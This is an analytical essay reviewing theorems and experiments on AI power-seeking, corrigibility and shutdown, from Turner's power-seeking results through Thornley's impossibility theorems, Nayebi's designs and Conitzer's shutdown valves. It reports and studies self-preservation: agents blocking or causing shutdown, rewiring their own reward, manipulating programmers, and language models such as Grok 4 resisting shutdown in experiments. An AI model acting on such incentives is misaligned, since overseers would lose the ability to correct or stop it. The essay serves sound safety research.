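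An appendix to the first paper addresses this problem. It describes an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, there are three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action that the agent would never find by trial and error. By the official definition, the agent tends to have more power on the right because there are more outcomes there. In practice, it can choose between two outcomes on the left but can reach only one on the right. The appendix defines a second kind of power, which replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually follow.

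This helps with agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. Ngo's other objection was that an agent's goals may differ from the reward function used to train it. For example, neural networks might easily learn rules of conduct but struggle to learn to plan for distant outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then score well without seeking power. Turner agreed that this objection was important. No theorem about optimal policies addresses it, and the sequel does so only in its speculation about trained goals.

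### What the theorems cover

Ofer Givoli, who discussed the paper with Turner at length online, argued that few readers could tell which environments the theorems apply to. He estimated that a reader has to understand about 20 definitions that build on one another, and the main text has 22 numbered ones. He thought this difficulty, along with some loose informal claims, made the results look more impressive than they were, though he did not deny that the paper proved something useful.

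One of his complaints was that the theorems generally don't apply where chance plays a role. Turner and colleagues do allow for chance, but they acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the required symmetry hard to find. The symmetry requires one option to contain an exact copy of the other. If one corridor leads to its room with probability 0.90 and another leads to an identical room with probability 0.89, neither option contains an exact copy of the other.

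Givoli also found an environment in which the optimal policy usually gives up power. An agent can wait where it is or move to any of four dead ends. Waiting keeps all five possibilities open, so with rewards drawn uniformly at random, the starting state has a power of 5/6 and each dead end has 1/2. But the best reward is in one of the dead ends four times out of five, and the optimal policy then goes there. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that it is "always" useful to take actions that allow strictly more control over the future. Turner agreed that the sentence was poorly worded, and the revised paper put more emphasis on the symmetries that the theorems require. One of its appendices uses a similar example to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power.

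Givoli's most far-reaching objection concerned how a model describes the world. Suppose a security camera films the robot, and the recording counts as part of the state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, because each produces a different recording. If the number of available actions never changes, the possible futures form a regular tree. No option leads to more outcomes than another, so the tendency to seek power disappears. Givoli found it absurd that adding a record of events, which changes nothing else, could make instrumental convergence vanish.

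Turner accepted that it vanishes if the count covers every reward function over the enlarged set of states, including those that reward particular recordings. He replied that the goals people would give an AI have more structure. Few of them depend on what is in a log, and the original results still hold for those that don't. This reply is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from a count over all reward functions until someone decides which differences between states an agent might care about.

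### Four ways of being switched off

Thorstad used this dependence to reverse the theorem's conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

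The reversal also occurs in the small example. If we split shutdown into four outcomes, keep A and B, and assign the rewards 1 to 6, there are 720 permutations, and each outcome gets the highest reward in 120 of them. One of the four shutdown outcomes is therefore best in 480 permutations, or two thirds of them, compared with one third when shutdown was a single outcome. The increase comes only from describing shutdown differently, since the machine is off in all four outcomes.

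Thorstad sees two replies. A defender of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling their agents about it. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad finds this more plausible, but it means giving up the method of counting states. If an agent can treat many dream states as one, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from a model that represents shutdown as one state.

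Turner's reply to Givoli suggests a way to keep part of the argument by counting only reward functions that give every dream state the same reward. There are then three distinct rewards to assign, and shutdown is again optimal in two of the six cases. But the result now depends on an assumption about which goals an agent is likely to have, the kind of assumption the theorem was supposed to avoid.

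A related objection is that permutations have little to do with how anyone builds an AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Counting permutations is relevant to behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. In his example, he has the chance to help an old lady across the street, but he could also rob, blackmail or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 make one of the crimes the best outcome, yet nobody would conclude that he was lucky not to become a criminal.

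Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a count is a sensible guide only in the absence of other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though finding one without bad incentives may still be hard. This is plausible, but small errors in a reward function don't have the same effect as permuting its rewards. If a designer intends rewards of 3 for shutdown, 2 for A and 1 for B, and gets each wrong by up to 0.4, shutdown still has the highest reward. Permutation is a better model of complete ignorance about an agent's values. We might be that ignorant about how a carefully trained system will act in situations very unlike its training, but not about all of its behaviour.

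Thorstad also offers some evidence that modern systems understand human values. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do during a long task. Experiments in which language models face an actual shutdown are a more direct test.

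### From keeping options open to taking over

Even if the theorems described real agents, they would leave a gap in the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would in fact pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that more money would help him do almost anything he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

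In his view, the 2021 theorem mainly supports the claim that an agent that already has a catastrophic goal would resist being shut down. This is useful against the argument that we can always switch an AI off, but it doesn't show that agents will have such goals. Benevolent agents can also seek power in Turner's sense. For example, an agent that wants to save whales will try to put itself in a good position to do so.

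Turner and colleagues leave this gap open. They only conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad's objection therefore applies less to the theorem than to anyone who cites it as proof that AI will try to take over.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what follows from assuming almost nothing about an agent's goals. According to Thorstad, the results show only that the agent will favour preserving its options, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that none of these tendencies amounts to seeking power in a troubling sense. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

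Gallow also warns that some definitions make the thesis true but empty. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, of course power is useful. Turner's version is not quite that empty, because Givoli's example shows that an optimal agent may give up power. But both Gallow and Thorstad conclude that a convincing argument would need substantial assumptions about the agents, such as how they learn and what they learn from.

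### Tarsney's partial vindication

Tarsney tried to find what is true in the thesis without relying on reward functions or infinite futures. His agents maximise expected utility as they move through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. He draws each agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. Every permutation of the utilities must be equally likely, every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something.

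Tarsney holds that a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). He compares four precise definitions of "wider".

| What the stronger position offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Almost certain to choose the stronger position |
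| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and others | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More likely to choose the stronger position |

The proofs for the first two rows use the fact that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent can never do worse there, whatever its goals. Because they don't count outcomes, splitting one outcome into four can't reverse these results, although it does reverse Turner's. But these results apply much less often, because most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others. For example, they don't apply to Dreamland if an agent that stays outside can't have the same dreams.

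Tarsney applies the first row to survival. If an agent that stays on could bring about the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, survival never leaves it worse off. He calls this assumption a modest idealisation, but it excludes any agent that cares whether it is off or merely idle, such as one that wants to obey an instruction to shut down.

He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

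An agent that is easy to please gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. In the first position, it can rule out the bad outcome and guarantee itself a utility of 1. In the second it expects 4/5, so it chooses the first. An agent that is hard to please gives only one outcome a utility of 1. It expects 1/2 in the first position and 3/5 in the second, so it chooses the second. Predicting which position an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

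The exception is an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For nearly any goal, such power is better than nearly any alternative. Tarsney thinks the thesis could predict the behaviour of a superhuman AI with that chance, unless pursuing it required great sacrifices or the AI's prospects were already excellent, but that it would be much less informative about AI systems in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything.

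Power as Tarsney defines it need not come at anyone's expense. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept whatever another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to defer will come into conflict, but Tarsney leaves the question of when to others. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. His result supports the view that the original thesis had some truth in it, and it rests on much weaker assumptions than Turner's about what agents want and what situations they face.

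### Turner's second thoughts

Turner eventually conceded Ngo's main point, writing that Ngo had been very right to call it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He called his failure to listen a "serious error" that had made his work much less impactful. He had also come to reject an idea behind the first paper, that a trained agent's goal is to get reward. In the footnotes of the sequel, he and Tadepalli explain that reward changes the network during training and so affects how it behaves later, but doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations.

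Turner later judged that the first paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and the sequel less so. He added disclaimers to the first paper. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he became more excited about shard theory, a different approach to how training shapes an agent's values. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning advanced AI.

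He remained proud of the first paper and thought it well written within its scope. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that use an internal utility function to choose between plans, for instance by comparing how many diamonds each plan would produce. He also thinks the sequel, unlike the first paper, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training.

This defence replaces the optimal policy with the assumption that an AI system contains something like a utility function and that this function could easily have been different. Researchers can investigate that assumption by examining trained systems, which they could never do for a policy that requires unlimited computation. But Dreamland still poses a problem, because the result of the count depends on how such an agent represents being switched off.

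### An expected result and a useful citation

The theorem's conclusion was already familiar in the field. Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all argued that intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI had proved a version of the thesis for a universe divided into regions. In their model, an agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad compared this to his grinding coffee beans every morning, since he cares little for their welfare, and found the result plausible but hardly new.

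Sceptics outside the field had more reason to be surprised. Turner and colleagues cite the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Steven Pinker when discussing the view that such fears come from treating machines like people. The theorem answers one form of this objection by deriving a tendency to avoid shutdown from the structure of an environment, without attributing any human instinct to the agent. But a sceptic who doubts that real systems resemble optimal agents can accept the proof and stay sceptical.

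This makes the 2021 theorem weak evidence for a funder who wants to know whether trained AI systems will seek power. Training is not part of the theorem, so Turner could have proved it just as easily in a world where trained systems never seek power. The extension to agents that are not optimal and the discovery that an optimal agent may give up power were less predictable. Turner also got a partial answer to his original puzzle, since states that leave many options open tend to be good for many goals at once. These results give the funder more reason to think well of Turner than to change their view of how dangerous AI is.

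The work was inexpensive by the field's standards, and the Long-Term Future Fund provided part of Turner's support. Several later theorems build on the paper, and philosophers treat it as a leading formal argument for instrumental convergence. One alignment researcher reported often recommending it to DeepMind researchers, especially reinforcement learning specialists, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's essay. The same researcher thought it plausible that the formalisation would help people design systems without incentives to seek power.

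Stating the worry in machine learning researchers' own terms is useful, even if the statement is too simple. It let Givoli, Thorstad and Tarsney identify the assumptions they rejected. But a reader who thought Turner had proved something about trained systems would have been persuaded by a misunderstanding, and Givoli's complaint suggests that this was an easy mistake to make. Turner himself thought the sequel was the better paper for explaining the risk to machine learning researchers, but whenever he imagined posting about it, he worried that he would reinforce misguided ideas about AI systems as utility maximisers.

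## Impossibility theorems for corrigible and shutdownable agents

The power-seeking theorems suggest that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The obvious remedy is to design an agent without such a reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to do this in *Corrigibility* for agents that maximise expected utility, but every design they examined failed. Other theorists have since proved more general results about why.

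Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or at least reports that they are broken, and builds new agents only if they are corrigible too. They studied the crudest form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real agent, but thought a small model would make the problem easier to understand.

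### The right price for shutting down

In the model, the agent acts, its programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards a safe shutdown. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
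- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not try to cause a press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Apart from this, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. The programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the agent can block the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks it.

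The programmers could add a reward of 10 units of utility for shutting down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not they press it, and blocking it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. But with a reward of 4, leaving the button alone is worth only 7, and the agent blocks it. With a reward of 16, leaving it alone is worth 13, but an agent that can press the button itself, losing 1 unit by doing so, gets 15. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a reward that is too low gives the agent a reason to prevent a press, and one that is too high gives it a reason to cause one. An agent that wants a press but can't reach the button might do something harmful so that its programmers press it.

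The right payment also changes with the agent's prospects. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutting down than it had the day before. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to its own destruction, so that it would not try to disarm a person waiting with a detonator. Soares and colleagues used a version of this idea in which the payment depends on the agent's first action, a:

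payment(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

E denotes expected value. The compensating term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's total expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. Once someone presses the button, the term is fixed and the agent can gain utility only by shutting down well. Until then, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody will ever press the button.

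### Where the payment fails

This false belief makes the agent neglect the shutdown behaviour of anything it builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would take effort that lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and the shutdown utility function assigns −1,000,000 to machines that carry on after a press. With this feature, the agent expects a utility of 9.99. Without it, the agent expects 10 if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it expects −1,000,000 plus a compensating term of 1,000,010, which is also 10. It therefore leaves the feature out. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a later article with the same title as Armstrong's, attributes the problem to the minus sign in such formulas and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

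The compensating utility also gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm cannot affect the coin. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle any device that pressed the button after good news. If its programmers tended to shut it down after good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

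Arbital describes several attempts at repair. In one, the agent treats the probability that the shutdown button is pressed as fixed at 25%. Such an agent would buy a lottery ticket, arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses, and act as if this gave it a 75% chance of winning. Christopher Olah, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI suggested looking for an action that is best given the probability of a press resulting from that action. In a simple version, such an action may not exist.

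Simple learning systems cause less trouble. A Q-learning agent, for example, doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because it judges each situation by the best action available in it, and an interruption doesn't lower that estimate. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved this for agents that cannot modify themselves, so their proof doesn't cover the problem with the construction machinery.

Soares and colleagues proved that particular combinations of two utility functions fail, and thought it possible that no simple combination would work, but none of this proves that the five conditions are incompatible. The proofs take only a few lines. It was surprising that the problem was hard at all, since it sounds like a matter of adding an off switch. Arbital calls it "surprisingly difficult" to solve even in principle.

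### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), therefore proved theorems about a wider class of agents, which need only have preferences between possible histories and between gambles over them. The agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. In the simplest case, its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem for this case has six conditions:

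- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It cares about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them.
- If it is indifferent between two results, it doesn't mind if probability shifts from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
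- It prefers one result to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of that result.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The main step of the proof is that tampering makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely.

This would do little harm if useful agents rarely had a preference about the button. Thornley's next theorem makes that unlikely for any agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between A and B, it prefers any improved version of A to B. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. There are 36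 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

A real agent would also have to spend time or effort on tampering, which might deter it. The last theorem concerns an agent patient enough to accept less now in return for more later. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards a day without facts as no better or worse than shutting down a day early. It would then rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down before tomorrow. So it would give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

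Readers of Omohundro or Soares and colleagues would have expected these conclusions, but Thornley added the list of conditions. If the proofs are right, an agent that is certain to leave its button alone must violate at least one of these conditions or have no preference about whether the button is pressed. An impossibility theorem is therefore useful in a way that a guarantee is not, because each condition is a place to look for a solution. Thornley also points out that people can be no more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than they are that it violates one of the conditions.

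For each condition, Thornley asked whether anyone could train a useful agent to break it, and whether breaking it would help. Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. An agent that can't think one step ahead is useless. The payment scheme breaks the condition about other options, because the size of the payment depends on what else the agent could have done, but it has the faults already described. Designers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but tampering takes many forms, including decoy buttons, misleading arguments and help from other agents, and the agent may learn to avoid only the forms it met in training. Even a general dislike might be too weak when the agent meets a much bigger opportunity than any in training.

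### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a result that sounds stronger. In a certain class of environments, no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions. The environments are Markov decision processes in which the agent sees only part of the current state. They have three special features:

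- An "off" action, after which the agent gets a reward of 0 forever.
- A "rewire" action, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which the reward function scores as positive.

Suppose the best task gives a reward of 1 per step, rewiring gives 2.1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The total discounted reward is at most 10 for perfect work and 21 for rewiring, so the agent rewires itself. It doesn't switch off, because switching off gives 0 and any positive reward is better. To get the agent to cause a catastrophe, the proof adds a valuable resource that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state.

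These assumptions contain nearly all of the conclusion. If one action permanently yields more reward than any task, a reward maximiser takes it. The proof also assumes that the agent uses the new rewards to evaluate a future in which it has been rewired. An agent that judges plans by its present goals would have no reason to rewire itself, just as someone who wants a clean flat gains nothing from a drug that makes dirt look attractive. Soares and colleagues expected capable agents to judge plans by their present goals and to protect their current utility functions from change.

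The part about shutdown has a different weakness. The proposition's definitions include no request from a person. The agent could switch off at any time, and the condition against causing a press requires it not to do so unprompted. The catastrophe is also less likely than it looks, because the extra resource is worth half as much as rewiring, so an agent that can rewire has no reason to pursue it.

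The proposition describes a real worry, that a system trained on reward may tamper with the reward. But it gives a funder little evidence about how likely tampering is, because that depends on what goals trained systems have and what they can alter, and the proposition assumes both.

### Dropping completeness

Thornley chose to drop the completeness condition. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent between them. For example, someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers another £100. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have led them to choose law.

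*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition called POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in a run of either length, but would have no preference between the short run and the long run in any of the 36 pairs. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply "Neutrality+", which roughly means that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of run is.

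Suppose the agent expects to find four facts in a short run and ten in a long one, and would find one fewer in either if it blocked the button. It only compares runs of the same length, four facts with three and ten with nine, so it leaves the button alone. Blocking would make a long run more likely, but the agent gives this no weight. Its designers therefore don't have to work out a compensating reward.

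To train such agents, researchers have them play the same small game repeatedly and reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a length. The agent earns the most reward by varying the length and performing as well as it can within each one. Thornley and others first tried this on simple agents, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to deep reinforcement learning and language models.

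In a typical game, the agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can step on a button that postpones the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues score the agent for neutrality, which is highest when it chooses each game length equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They also score its "usefulness", the coins it collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores in these grids.

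Thornley's proof clearly changed what researchers did. It listed completeness as a condition, and several people then developed a way of training agents to violate it. It is less clear from the experiments whether the agents have incomplete preferences. Varying the length of the games also earns the most reward over a series, so an agent with complete preferences about total reward would do the same. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to see what the agents do when a long game becomes slightly more rewarding and nothing penalises repetition.

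Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent postpones the end and collects 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 on average. Both get a perfect score for "usefulness", because the score compares each result only with results from games of the same length. If the long game offered more coins, the loss would be larger. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins captures better.

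How much this matters depends on who controls the length of a run. The neutral agent loses coins because, in the game, it decides when to stop. If an agent's owners decide instead, they can leave it running and lose nothing from its neutrality. The loss is real for agents that have to keep themselves running, for instance by renewing their own access to a server.

Incomplete preferences also don't determine what such an agent will build. Thornley argues that the agent won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely, so it won't sacrifice anything to hide the creation of other agents, and people will probably notice. The agent would also face its own alignment problem, since it would have to get the new agents to do what it wants. This argument is about likelihood and doesn't prove that the condition on successors holds.

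### Safety terms that outweigh the task

Nayebi's design gives an agent five utility terms. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The term for side effects extends the penalty that led Turner to his work on power. Nayebi calls the order lexicographic, meaning that a term matters only when the agent's options tie on every higher-priority term. In practice, the design multiplies each term by a weight and adds them up, with the weights far enough apart that obedience outweighs the other terms.

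Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the requirements if the task is worth between −1 and 1. An agent that waits for approval, keeps the switch working and does as badly as possible on everything else scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without approval and does as well as possible on everything else scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting is therefore always better, and Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in a one-round game waits and tells the truth.

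The theorem follows almost directly from the weights, but it also establishes how large they must be. The design still uses a single stream of reward, since the five terms add up to one number in each round. It avoids the no-go proposition because the new game has no action that overwrites the reward. If the game had such an action, and that action yielded more than twice the best possible total, the argument for rewiring would apply to this agent too.

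Over many rounds, an agent might disobey now to gain more later. The proof rules this out by making obedience in one round worth more than anything the agent could gain in all later rounds combined. Raising the weight on obedience doesn't always achieve this, because it also raises how much the agent could gain later. Nayebi's appendix shows that the weights alone are enough only if the discount factor γ is below a limit, which depends on how the design measures side effects and is never higher than 1/3. When γ is 1/3, a reward five rounds away counts for 1/243 as much as an immediate one. The guarantee therefore covers only very impatient agents, which Thornley's theorem on patience suggests would be the least useful.

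For more patient agents, the appendix recommends clipping rewards (capping their size). It is hard to see how this helps, since capping the reward in every round also limits how much an agent can gain by obeying in one round.

Nayebi also allows for errors in learning and planning and proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever disobeys, lies or does something irreversible. But the limit grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 1/3, ten rounds multiply the error by 29,524, so the limit is informative only if the errors are tiny. The theorem also assumes that any new agent inherits the same five terms, so the design meets the condition on successors by definition.

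The terms must also be right. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy, for example, and regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning. Soares and colleagues had earlier warned against penalizing deception in an agent that still gains from it, because the agent will look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

The same paper proves that whether an agent will ever break the rules is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every agent and every environment. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and describes an agent that stays idle while the program runs and does something catastrophic if it finishes. A method that could classify all such agents could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result matters for someone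 who has to inspect an unknown agent, such as one that an attacker has altered. Engineers can still design a particular agent so that they can verify it.

Nayebi adds that if the inspector looks only a limited number of steps ahead, a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation is zero. This looks too strong as stated, because an agent might misbehave only when its environment produces one particular 50-digit number, which no feasible number of trial runs would be likely to find. A fast test that caught every such case would also solve problems that most computer scientists think have no fast method.

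*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines elements of both designs. It models shutdown as a game between a person and an assistant that is unsure what the person wants. It concludes that a safe assistant needs incomplete preferences and some values that no amount of anything else can outweigh, which finite weights can only approximate.

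### An agent that wants to shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, keeps all of Thornley's conditions but gives up the aim that the agent not try to cause its own shutdown. If an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it, designers could make shutdown an AI's main goal and make it hard to achieve. A weak system would fail to shut itself down and would turn to its second goal of doing useful work. A dangerously strong system would succeed in shutting itself down.

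Conitzer imagines an AI that wants to be shut down, held inside two nested enclosures with an off button between them. The inner enclosure is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out to reach the button. The outer one is as strong as possible, so that the AI has no easier route than the button. For example, the AI's makers could set up a public web page and tell the AI that a single visit to it triggers shutdown. The AI would then shut down as soon as it gained free access to the internet or learned to manipulate someone into visiting the page.

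Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had proposed something similar in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They argued that its best-known problem, that the AI might threaten people until they switch it off, is not so serious. Conitzer lists many other ways it could fail. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first build other systems to make sure it stays off. An AI that reasons about similar AIs might help them shut down too, hoping they will do the same for it. If the system keeps switching itself off, its owners may also defeat the purpose of the design by strengthening the inner enclosure until the system stays on.

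The design supplements other safety measures, so a proof that it can't make things worse would be useful. Conitzer explains that such a proof is impossible in general, because an AI that escaped control might turn out to be benevolent, and shutting it down would then be a loss. The proof would have to assume that people want any AI with uncomfortably strong abilities to shut down, whatever good it might have done. Most people would probably accept that assumption. It is harder to assume that the designers have thought of every dangerous ability and made each one open the inner enclosure.

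### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems support the fear behind this work, that people could not switch off an AI about to cause a catastrophe. One of his objections is that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does given its preferences about the button, but leaves out how a request changes those preferences. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it if Thorstad tells him to. If people urgently ask an AI to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an AI that understands this may want to shut down. An AI that values people's wishes may also prefer not to tamper with the button after a request, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

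The objection is right that a request can change what an agent prefers. But the preferences of the agent in Soares and colleagues' model also depend on the button, and the agent is willing to shut down once the button has been pressed. The problem arises before then, when the agent foresees the press and acts to prevent it. Thorstad's version of the model doesn't cover this case because it puts the request before the agent's chance to tamper.

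Treating a request as evidence also works only if the agent knows what evidence it needs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that agents trying to learn what people value can lose their incentive to obey if there are mistakes in the range of goals they consider. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and is willing to learn, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

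Thorstad argues more broadly that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being indifferent to a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. The theorems concern any preference about the button, however trivial its cause, so they can't show that agents would resist shutdown when human survival was at stake. That conclusion needs further premises about how little the agents care about people. Thornley argues that full alignment is hard, but Thorstad is right that this falls well short of establishing those premises. The theorems can still guide the design of agents, since resisting shutdown to finish a minor task is a fault worth fixing.

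Thorstad also raises his objection to counting permuted goals against Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 theorem, which assumes that a trained agent is equally likely to have any goal that fits its behaviour in training. Modern systems generalise better than this assumption implies. But their designers still can't be sure how a system will generalise to a situation as unusual as its own shutdown, and experiments can address this directly.

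### What language models do when someone tells them to stop

Thorstad summarises a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

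Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. With an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With the added instruction to comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained in the instructions that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next task. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, although this should have given an agent that wanted to survive a reason to resist.

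These results suggest that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models were told to finish a task but not clearly told that stopping mattered more. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one kind of task, that continuing would have caused no harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

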